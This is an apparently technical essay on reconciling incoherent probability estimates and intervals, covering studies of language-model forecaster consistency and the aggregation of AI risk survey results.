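The rule that a child's probability cannot exceed its parent's matters most for AI surveys, but following it is one of the weaker signs of accuracy. A model's error rate on college-level questions in a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. A forecaster's record of following the rule is therefore no better a guide to its accuracy than an ordinary exam result. Following the multiplication rule was a much better sign of accuracy. A survey could use that rule by asking for the parent, the child's share and the child separately, although nobody has shown that the correlation holds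 for human experts. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that better models may just be better at both forecasting and consistency.

The researchers then tried to use consistency to improve forecasts. For each question, their program generated related ones, such as the opposite of the question or a paraphrase, asked a small OpenAI model for all the probabilities, and adjusted the answers until they agreed. Repeating this up to four times made the model more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but did not reliably improve the accuracy of the forecasts or their consistency on other rules.

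This doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers the whole set of related answers, whereas Paleka and colleagues needed a better answer to the original question. Averaging in a paraphrase would help if the two answers had independent errors, so the lack of a reliable gain suggests that the model made much the same mistake in both. Enforcing a few rules isn't enough to ensure accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly consistent on opposites and paraphrases.

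Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on share prices. For each of 100 combinations of share and date, they gave each model 60 days of the share's returns and asked 14 separate questions about the next day, such as the chance of a fall of more than one standard deviation. They measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. To make the answers coherent, at least one probability must change by at least the same amount, and none needs to change by more. The average was 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

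The models' rankings for coherence and accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence varied by a factor of about 100, while the worst Brier score, 0.216, was only 10% higher than the best, 0.197. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 by coherence and only 32 by accuracy. A large difference in coherence may therefore correspond to a small difference in accuracy, at least for daily share returns, which are hard to predict. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training, which would make their accuracy scores less reliable.

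Changes to the prompt also easily raised or lowered coherence. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of its incoherence, while adding the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" to questions asked separately increased it substantially. Neither change gave the model any useful new information about the share. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical each time Andrews and Sarkar repeated the questions.

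### When consistency made one system worse and another better

Making a set of estimates perfectly coherent can make it much less accurate if the method discards good answers. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) shows this with Jev and Laya, two systems that sort text into categories. One test used 1,000 customer requests, each belonging to one of 150 specific types. These types were grouped into 10 broad categories of 15.

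Joy asked both systems for the probability of each specific type directly. He also asked for the probability of each broad category, and for the probability of each type assuming its category was correct. Multiplying the last two, as in multiplying a parent's probability by a child's share, gives a second set of probabilities for the 150 types that always agrees with the category probabilities.

| System | Correct with direct answers | Correct with rebuilt answers | Change |
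|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% | −22.9 points |
| Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% | +21.3 points |

The Brier scores changed in the same directions, and so did the results on two other datasets. Jev was better at choosing a specific type than a broad category, so rebuilding its estimates from the category probabilities made its answers worse. When a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev correctly gave "pay bill" a probability of 100%. When asked for the category, it gave utilities the highest probability and gave 0% to banking, where the dataset places bill payments. The rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was therefore zero, and the system chose "calculator".

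Laya had the opposite weakness, in that it struggled to choose among 150 options. In a smaller check, its direct answer changed 62% of the time when Joy listed the same options in another order. Working through categories gave it shorter lists to choose from, but its rebuilt answers were still much less accurate than Jev's.

Joy's method replaces the direct answers completely, whereas a projection would have compromised between the two sets, so the Brier guarantee does not apply to her method. A survey that calculates a specific risk from a general estimate and a share could likewise discard a better direct answer. With customer requests, Joy could look up the right category and see which answers to keep.

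A system's confidence can also become less reliable while its choices improve. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate grew from 4.6 to 12.4 points. That would benefit an application that only acts on the top choice, but might harm one that refers uncertain cases to a person, because it relies on the confidence to identify likely errors.

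### What carries over to AI catastrophes

The guarantee also applies to AI risk forecasts, because it doesn't depend on past outcomes, but it ensures very little improvement for the AI Impacts means. If equal weights move both 2023 means to 17.8% and neither disaster happens, the combined Brier score falls from 0.0639 to 0.0634, an improvement of less than 1%.

An error shared by both estimates would matter far more, and reconciling them cannot reveal it. If both events had a 1% chance, estimates of 17.8% would add 0.056 to the expected score, about 110 times the reduction from reconciliation.

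The percentage gains from the experiments do not carry over, because answers to the AI questions contain much less inconsistency to remove. The evidence for weighting people by coherence comes mostly from questions that some participants could answer from knowledge. A student may know who first walked on the moon, but nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, so a coherent answer about extinction is a much weaker sign of expertise. Coherence might still identify people who read the questions carefully, which would be a reason to check for misreadings before averaging.

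Researchers can measure coherence before events resolve. Andrews and Sarkar did so for share returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found GPT-OSS-120B three to four times as incoherent as in its next-day forecasts. They cannot yet tell whether its long-range forecasts are also less accurate. The correlations between coherence and accuracy on resolved questions might hold for distant ones, or they might depend on the models having seen many similar events. The second possibility is most worrying for forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe.

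Researchers could learn more by adding nested survey questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether an AI system will cause a certain kind of financial loss, and whether it will do so through a cyberattack. These questions would show whether the same respondents tend to overestimate specific events or general ones. They could not show which of two estimates as close as 16.2% and 17.8% is more accurate. Even if 17.8% were exactly right, its advantage in Brier score would take about 9,000 independent events to reach two standard errors. By contrast, if events that people put at 17.8% really happened 5% of the time, about 50 independent events would be enough to show that 5% was the better forecast. AI incidents in the same year are unlikely to be independent, so a real survey would need more. Its respondents might also make different errors about extinction.

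## Do the methods still hold when the estimates are intervals?

Many AI risk estimates include a low and a high value as well as a best guess. A child's interval can lie partly above its parent's. For example, the child's might be 5% to 15% when the parent's is 2% to 8%. What the ends of the intervals mean determines whether this is a contradiction and how to repair it.

### What an interval can mean

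In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the experts who answered and recalculating the mean. It shows how much the mean might change if other, similar experts had taken part, and it does not contain 95% of the answers. Its width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Panels in this study had between 34 and 163 members, so the standard deviation of the answers was between 14 and 31 points. More experts would narrow the confidence interval but leave the spread of answers about the same.

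*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of interval. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the quantities in a model of a cyberattack, such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step succeeds. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Someone who answers "2% to 8%" with 90% confidence has given a 90% credible interval. With 60% confidence, the same range would express about twice as much uncertainty, because the expert sees a 40% chance that the truth lies outside it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that these intervals describe what the expert does not know about a quantity, not how much it varies from one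 attack to the next.

A source can also give lower and upper probabilities without ranking the values between them. An analyst who puts the chance of a disaster at "at least 5% and at most 15%" has not said that 10% is more plausible than 6%. Other reports give the spread of opinion, such as the range covering the middle half of the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, that range spanned 19 percentage points for the general extinction question.

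### Why the two ends cannot be reconciled separately

An obvious shortcut is to reconcile the low ends as if they were ordinary estimates, and then do the same with the high ends. This can turn an interval inside out. With equal weights and a partition of two children, the reconciled value of child 1 is

(2 × child 1 − child 2 + parent) / 3.

Suppose child 1 is 8% to 9%, child 2 is 0% to 6%, and the parent is 4% to 5%. For child 1, the low ends give (16 − 0 + 4)/3 = 6.67% and the high ends give (18 − 6 + 5)/3 = 5.67%, so its new low end is one percentage point above its new high end.

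The minus sign causes the problem. A higher value for child 2 leaves less of the parent for child 1, so child 1 is lowest when child 2 is highest. If any combination of values within the three intervals is possible, an analyst has to reconcile them all. Child 1 then ranges from (16 − 6 + 4)/3 = 4.67% to (18 − 0 + 5)/3 = 7.67%. (Ruling out negative values for child 2 lowers the upper figure to 7%.)

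With a parent and only one child, the shortcut of reconciling the low ends and high ends separately never puts the low end above the high end, because raising either estimate never lowers a reconciled value. It can still give a poor answer. For a parent of 2% to 8% and a child of 5% to 15%, the low ends average 3.5% and the high ends average 11.5%, so both events get 3.5% to 11.5%. But the original intervals already allow some coherent pairs, such as 7% for the parent and 6% for the child. If the source intended the original ends as firm limits, the child cannot be as low as 3.5% and the parent cannot be as high as 11.5%.

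### Tightening lower and upper probabilities

Nau treats a lower probability as the price at which a person will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and an upper probability as the price at which they will sell one. The person won't trade at prices between the two. He proves that a trader can guarantee a profit from this person unless at least one probability distribution lies within all of the person's ranges. The statistician Peter Walley calls this condition avoiding sure loss.

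Ranges of 2% to 8% for the parent and 5% to 15% for the child meet the condition, since the parent could be 7% and the child 6%. But the condition is so easy to meet that ranges of 0% to 100% for every event also meet it. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) calls such bounds vacuous. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes that the condition does not even prevent a child's lower probability from exceeding its parent's, as 5% exceeds 2% here. Someone who will pay 5 cents for a ticket on the child should pay at least as much for one on the parent, so their stated price of 2 cents for the parent ticket is too low.

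Walley's natural extension gives the lowest and highest probability of each event among all the distributions that fit every stated range. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) shows that the resulting lower bounds are the smallest fully consistent ones that are at least as high as the stated ones. They therefore add nothing that the source has not already implied.

Nau calculates such bounds by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. Let x be the probability that only the parent happens and y the probability that both events happen. Neither can be negative, they cannot sum to more than 1, and the stated ranges require

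0.02 ≤ x + y ≤ 0.08 and 0.05 ≤ y ≤ 0.15.

The parent's probability, x + y, cannot be less than the child's, y, so the parent's is at least 5% and the child's is at most 8%. Both ranges narrow to 5% to 8%. The parent could still be 8% and the child 5%, but not the reverse, so anyone who uses the new ranges also has to keep the rule that the parent's probability is at least as high as the child's.

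Murray and colleagues considered methods of this kind for their AI risk models but chose another approach, partly because the calculations can be demanding. That is a fair reason in a model with dozens of connected quantities, but the calculation for one parent and one child takes only two comparisons.

Walley calls ranges "coherent" if natural extension would leave them unchanged. "Tight" is clearer here, since "coherent" already has two meanings. If ranges are tight, a child's lower end is never above its parent's lower end, and the same goes for the upper ends. But the children's ends don't have to add up to the parent's, even when the children partition it. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) notes that a cautious analyst may take the lowest probability that any of several experts gives. The three coherent experts in the earlier example, whose medians did not add up, put each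 child between 1% and 5% and the parent between 6% and 10%. The children's lower ends sum to 2%, not 6%, because no single expert gave both children 1%, but ordinary reconciliation would treat this difference as an error.

### When no coherent pair fits

Now suppose the parent is 2% to 5% and the child is 8% to 15%. No distribution fits, because the child's lowest value is above the parent's highest. The person will buy a ticket on the child for 8 cents and sell a ticket on the parent for 5 cents, and so will lose at least 3 cents whatever happens. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) describes this general kind of sure loss for lower bounds. Natural extension needs at least one distribution that fits, so the analyst must change at least one of the stated endpoints.

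One option is to widen the ranges until they meet. Nau gives a linear program that finds the smallest widening that allows at least one distribution to fit, with weights that make more trusted ends move less. With equal weights, the parent's upper end rises by 1.5 points, the child's lower end falls by 1.5 points, and they meet at 6.5%. If the parent's upper end has three times the weight, it rises by only 0.75 points, and they meet at 5.75%. In both cases only one pair of values fits, so ranges that contradict each other give a more precise result than the overlapping ranges, which left a range of three points. An analyst can avoid this false precision by widening the ranges further, though the ranges themselves don't show how much is enough. For example, moving every end outward by 3 points gives 5% to 8% for both events.

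Another option is to take every pair of values, one from each range, and project it onto the nearest coherent pair. The child is above the parent in every pair here, so both values in each pair move to their average. Both events therefore get a range from (2 + 8)/2 = 5% to (5 + 15)/2 = 10%. This keeps some of the uncertainty, and each projected pair is certain to have a better Brier score than the pair it replaces. However, the parent can now be 10%, twice the highest value in its original range. I would use this only when no pair is coherent, because otherwise the analyst could discard the incoherent pairs instead of moving them.

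*How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) corrects the bounds themselves by finding the nearest consistent set under a Bregman divergence, the same family of distances that guarantees improvement for point estimates. It works with belief functions, a type of lower probability that lets evidence support a group of outcomes without dividing that support among them. The correction depends on the choice of divergence and on the theory the numbers are supposed to follow. In one example, the same incoherent numbers can be corrected to any member of a family of belief functions. Treating the numbers as ordinary probabilities selects one member, and treating them as necessity measures, a more restricted type of belief function, selects another.

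Correcting bounds by distance can also conflict with natural extension. In the overlapping example, the lower bounds were 2% for the parent and 5% for the child. Natural extension raises the parent's bound to 5%. The nearest consistent pair under squared distance is 3.5% for both, which weakens the claim about the child. If the source had good grounds for "at least 5%", the distance correction discards information. That correction makes more sense if the source stated its bounds carelessly and either could be wrong.

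The ranges may also come from different experts. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, explains why two simple ways of combining them work badly. If the analyst keeps every distribution that at least one expert accepts, the ranges can only widen as more experts join, so the vaguest experts determine the result. If the analyst keeps only the distributions that all the experts accept, the ranges can only shrink, and the experts may have no distribution in common.

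Nau instead lets each expert give several ranges for the same event and state what share of their betting money they would risk on each. An expert would risk more on a wide range than on a narrow one. The combined view is an average weighted by the experts' stakes, and the size of any conflict is the profit a trader could guarantee, as a share of the total stake. In his example, one expert puts an event at no more than 40%, another puts it at no less than 50%, and the guaranteed profit is 5% of the stake. Suppose one expert put the parent at no more than 5%, another put the child at no less than 8%, and both would risk all their betting money on those limits. With equal stakes, the profit would be about 1.6%. The method still gives an answer when experts contradict each other, but experts must provide much more than a low and a high value.

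### Why percentiles do not add

A credible interval summarises a distribution, which describes how plausible each value is. The means of these distributions add up across a partition, but the ends of the intervals generally do not. Suppose a judge thinks that each of two children has a probability somewhere between 0% and 10%, with every value equally plausible. The 90% credible interval for each child is 0.5% to 9.5%. Adding the ends would give the parent an interval of 1% to 19%. If the two values are independent, the parent's 90% interval is 3.2% to 16.8%, because the two values are rarely both near the same extreme.

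How strongly the parts depend on each other can matter a great deal when there are many of them. *Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) gives an example with 1,000 products whose sales all respond to one common factor. That factor accounts for only 1% of the variance in a single product's sales but 91% of the variance in total sales, because the products' separate variations mostly cancel while the common factor moves them all together. An analyst who assumed independence would put the standard deviation of the total at 316 units, when it is really 1,048.

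*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Modelling the dependence is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. But ignoring it can distort even the mean when probabilities are multiplied. Suppose an attack must succeed at three steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 80%. If the three chances are independent, the attack's mean chance of success is 12.5%. If they are always equal, it is 17%.

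Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence. They fit a distribution to each expert's answers and simulate the attack many times, drawing all the values in one simulation from the same expert. An expert who thinks attackers are generally skilled can therefore raise several values at once. The experts also estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous step succeeded, which is like asking survey respondents for the child's share of its parent. Every simulated set of values is therefore coherent and needs no reconciliation.

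### Discarding incoherent values or moving them

When separate questions produce conflicting distributions, an analyst can either condition on coherence, by discarding the incoherent pairs of values, or project those pairs onto coherent ones. Suppose the parent's probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 8%, the child's is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the two values are independent.

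Conditioning keeps only the pairs in which the child is no higher than the parent. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with corners at (5, 5), (8, 5) and (8, 8), where the parent's value comes first. The average point of a triangle is the average of its corners, so the means are 7% for the parent and 6% for the child. Projection replaces both values in each incoherent pair with their average and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

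| | Parent's mean | Parent's 90% interval | Child's mean | Child's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 5% | 2.3% to 7.7% | 10% | 5.5% to 14.5% |
| After conditioning | 7% | 5.7% to 7.9% | 6% | 5.1% to 7.3% |
| After projection | 7.5% | 4.7% to 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.7% to 10.3% |

Conditioning does for distributions what natural extension does for ranges, and all the values it keeps lie between 5% and 8%. It also leaves some probability for the parent to happen without the child, which projection mostly does not. But conditioning discards 92.5% of the original pairs as incoherent, so most likely at least one distribution was wrong. Conditioning assumes that both were right, and its narrow intervals depend on that assumption.

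The result of conditioning also depends on treating the two estimates as independent, but someone who is pessimistic about one event is probably pessimistic about the other. If the parent's value rose from 2% to 8% in exact step with the child's rise from 5% to 15%, the child would be higher in every pair and conditioning would discard them all. Projection would still give a mean of 7.5% for both. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly against conditioning for forecasts of counts, because conditioning leaves in place an assumption of independence that their trained method can correct.

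A survey about AI has no outcomes to train on, so the choice between conditioning and projection depends on how much the analyst trusts the stated distributions. Conditioning is reasonable if they represent the analyst's real uncertainty, including any dependence, before the logical rule is applied. If the question wording probably pushed one of them too high or too low, projection is safer because it does not increase confidence as the conflict grows.

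### Reconciling whole forecasts

Forecasters with good records usually use projection. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) does this by simulation. The forecaster draws many sets of values from the joint forecast for all the series and multiplies each set by the projection matrix used to reconcile point forecasts. Each resulting set adds up, and together the sets represent the reconciled distribution. The forecaster can then read off an interval for any series, but the ends of those intervals still won't add up.

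*Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* offers two ways to generate the draws. One assumes that the errors follow a known distribution, and the other makes no assumption about their shape. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) proves that, for normal distributions, MinT's projection gives each series a better logarithmic score than the equal-weights projection does.

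Normal distributions fit small probabilities poorly. One with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points puts about 16% of its weight below zero. An analyst could instead use distributions that stay between 0 and 1, as Murray and colleagues do, and project each draw onto the nearest coherent point. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* also defines projection in this general way for curved constraints, but its more refined versions of projection still need the variances of past errors.

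### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a forecaster's past errors, and guarantees how often they will contain the outcome. Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, combine it with reconciliation. The forecaster sets aside some past cases for calibration, forecasts each one, and sorts the errors from lowest to highest. With 99 cases, a 90% interval for the next outcome runs from the new forecast plus the 5th error to the new forecast plus the 95th. In general, if the target is 1 − α and there are T calibration cases, the chance that the interval contains the outcome is

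at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 2/(T + 1).

For 99 cases and a 90% target, the probability that an interval contains the true value is between 90% and 92%. The lower limit holds however bad the forecasts are, because poor forecasts have large errors and so produce wide intervals. The upper limit also requires that no two errors are identical.

Principato and colleagues take the hierarchy into account by reconciling the forecasts before they calculate the errors. The guarantee still holds for each series. If the errors follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution, reconciliation also makes the intervals no larger overall, and possibly smaller. They measure overall size by a weighted sum of squared widths, averaged over possible data. A forecaster who knew the true covariances of the errors could get this result for every series separately, but in practice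 has to estimate them.

This guarantee applies to one series at a time. If a parent and two children each have a 90% interval, all three intervals might contain their outcomes only 70% of the time. Principato and colleagues also describe a version that covers all the series together, but it produces a multidimensional ellipsoid, which is harder to use than a list of intervals. Both versions assume that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Principato and colleagues acknowledge that data collected over time often break this assumption, and they test their results only on artificial data.

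The method cannot give a useful interval for AI catastrophes because there are too few past cases. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, its 90% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Even a long record would not produce a range for the probability of a catastrophe, because a conformal interval is meant to contain the outcome itself. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, a forecast that it will not happen is correct 95% of the time, so a valid 90% forecast could exclude the disaster. The method would work better for counts, such as the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks next year, in total and by type.

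### Matching the repair to the interval

The table lists a suitable repair for each kind of interval, and what an analyst would need to carry it out.

| What the interval is | Suitable repair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper probabilities that some coherent pair fits | Natural extension | The ranges and the logical rule |
| Lower and upper probabilities that no coherent pair fits | Ask again, or widen or project the ranges | A view on which ends to trust |
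| Credible interval | Condition or project the whole distribution | The distributions and how they depend on each other |
| Confidence interval for a panel's mean | Repair the means in each resampled panel | Individual answers |
| Spread of opinion | Repair each person's answers, then recalculate the spread | Individual answers to both questions |
| Prediction interval for a count | Probabilistic reconciliation or conformal prediction | Past forecasts and outcomes |

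Using the wrong row can give absurd results. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 95% confidence intervals for the means are about 15.0% to 17.4% for the general question and 17.4% to 21.4% for the control question. If an analyst mistook these for lower and upper probabilities, natural extension would put both events between 17.42% and 17.44%, where the unrounded intervals overlap. A survey can't measure the risk of extinction that precisely. The precision-weighted mean of 17.1% has a confidence interval of about 16% to 18%, which describes researchers' average answer, not the risk itself.

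An analyst who has the individual answers can resample the respondents many times, calculate both means each time, and repair any pair that conflicts. The middle 95% of the repaired means is the new interval. If the same people answered both questions, resampling people rather than separate answers keeps each person's two answers together. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could extend their bootstrap this way if a later round asked the same experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

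Percentiles of opinion often need no repair. A coherent panel's median for the child cannot be above its median for the parent, and the same is true of the 25th percentile and every other one. If a survey of a single panel breaks this rule, the analyst should find and correct the incoherent answers before recalculating the spread. Adjusting the published ends of the interval would hide the source of the conflict and change a record of what people said.
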